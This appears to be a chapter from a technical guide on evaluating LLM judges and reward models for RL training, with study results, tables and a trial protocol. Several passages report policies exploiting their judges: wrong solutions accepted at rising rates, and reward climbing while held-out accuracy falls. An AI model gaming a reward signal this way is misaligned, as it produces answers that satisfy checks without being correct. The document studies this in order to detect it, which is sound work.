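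| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong solutions accepted, before | Wrong solutions accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |

Acceptance of wrong solutions generally rose less for judges with a higher AUC. Over the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and this rise, measured as a share of the largest possible rise, was −0.69. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14, and two judges with almost the same AUC (0.844 and 0.842) ended ten points apart. Even the best judge came to accept nearly half of the wrong solutions.

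The danger may depend more on the judge's own ability than on its lead over the policy, contrary to a popular view. In Wang's study, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion policy than the 7-billion judge had over the 1.5-billion policy, but it reached the main threshold for accepting wrong solutions after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the other pairing. The study's 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of ability from that of the lead, and none included a judge clearly weaker than its policy.

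### Less accurate verdicts that train better policies

Less accurate verdicts from a judge can still give a policy more to learn from. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria. The judges either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10.

The policy wrote eight answers to each question and learnt from the differences in their rewards. If six of the eight receive 0.8, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the policy can't learn which of those six answers is best. If all eight receive the same reward, it learns nothing from the question. Ratings produced fewer ties than true-or-false marks in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject.

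Ratings led to better test scores than true-or-false marks in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily be chance. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than that judge's true-or-false marks in all four settings tested. The average improvement was only about one point out of 100, and a larger model from the judge's own family graded the tests.

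In other comparisons, the more accurate judging method usually also trained the better policy. Judging all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in 7 of 8 settings and produced the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Having the judge give its verdict before its explanation produced the highest accuracy in 5 of 8 settings and the best average score in 12 of 16 comparisons. A team using a generative judge should measure how often the policy's answers tie, as well as how often the verdicts are right.

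The judges were also useful without any policy training. When they chose the best of 4 answers, their choice scored 7.8 points higher on average than a single answer. With 40 answers, the gain was 17.2 points.

### Why equal accuracy can lead to unequal policies

Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair the same, but training doesn't. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy with a fixed list of possible answers. When the answers have nothing in common that training on one could carry over to another, the push that training gives to each answer is

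push = probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Overrating a bad answer that the policy often writes does the most harm. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes have little effect. The exact score of a bad answer usually does not matter either, as long as it stays below the average.

Some of a judge's errors help training. Suppose the policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a bad one otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. The push towards an answer is its probability times the amount its reward exceeds this average, which is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent one. Training on the true rewards would make the policy settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. A judge that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would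 send the policy straight towards the excellent one.

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the reference evaluator. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average. This version usually predicted improvement better, but still weakly.

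Held-out accuracy best predicts a judge's usefulness when the judge only has to choose among finished answers. *RewardBench 2* compared 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark scores and the quality of the answers they picked from 16 candidates. In its 17 policy-training runs, low scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced equally good policies. Results were worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. It is therefore better to build the judge from the policy's own base model where possible than to download the top judge on a leaderboard.

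*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) found a smaller difference between the two uses. The researchers trained ten judges on labels with different amounts of noise and used each in turn as the reference for evaluating the others. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results when the judge picked the best of several answers and 0.61 when it was used to train a policy. The most informative test pairs for policy training set a very good answer against a middling one, while pairs of a middling and a poor answer worked better for picking. A held-out set of typical answers may contain few pairs with a very good answer, so the team should add some to its test.

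Held-out accuracy can predict usefulness very well in other conditions. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong correlation between reward accuracy on held-out recordings and the performance of policies in simulated robot tasks. Those reward models learnt from the simulator's true rewards, so their errors were probably less systematic than those of a judge trained on 300 human labels. The team can rely on held-out accuracy to reject weak judges, but it is a poor way to choose between two reasonably accurate ones.

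### A short trial before the full training run

The most direct test of a reward is to train a policy with it and ask people to judge the policy's answers. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained a language model with several reward models and put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Among the best reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce policies that people liked less.

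A small team can run a cheaper version. Suppose it has two candidates, the judge it trained and its prompted baseline:

1. Train a policy with each candidate from the same starting model, using the same prompts and number of steps.
2. Save an early and a late checkpoint from each run, at steps fixed in advance.
3. Collect about 190 new prompts that no judge or policy has trained on, and have the starting model and the four checkpoints answer each one.
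4. Show raters the five answers in random order, without saying where they came from, and ask them to rank them.
5. Have each candidate judge score the answers from its own run and the starting model, and compare its ranking with the raters'.

As calculated in the previous chapter, 190 prompts are enough to detect a 60% preference between two policies with reasonable reliability. With 100 prompts, the team could reliably detect only a preference of about 64% or more.

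| What people prefer | What the judge prefers | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Late over early, and early over the start | The same | Use the judge for a run of this length |
| Early over late | Late | Stop at the early checkpoint, or refresh the judge before continuing |
| The start over both | Both over the start | Reject the judge |
| No clear difference | Late | Collect more comparisons before training further |
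| No clear difference | Nearly equal scores | Look for ties, or train for longer |

A short training run can expose a bad reward. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the reward rose between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of the run, accuracy on a larger set had fallen by 43 points.

A judge that passes a short trial can still fail in a longer run. One of the story-writing policies improved until step 320 and then declined, and those in Liu and colleagues' study often changed their behaviour only after 700 to 1,000 steps. If the team trains for longer than it tested, it should repeat the human comparison at the new checkpoint.

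Someone should also read 20 or 30 answers from the late checkpoint one after another, because a rater who sees one story per prompt cannot tell that nearly all the others open with the same line.
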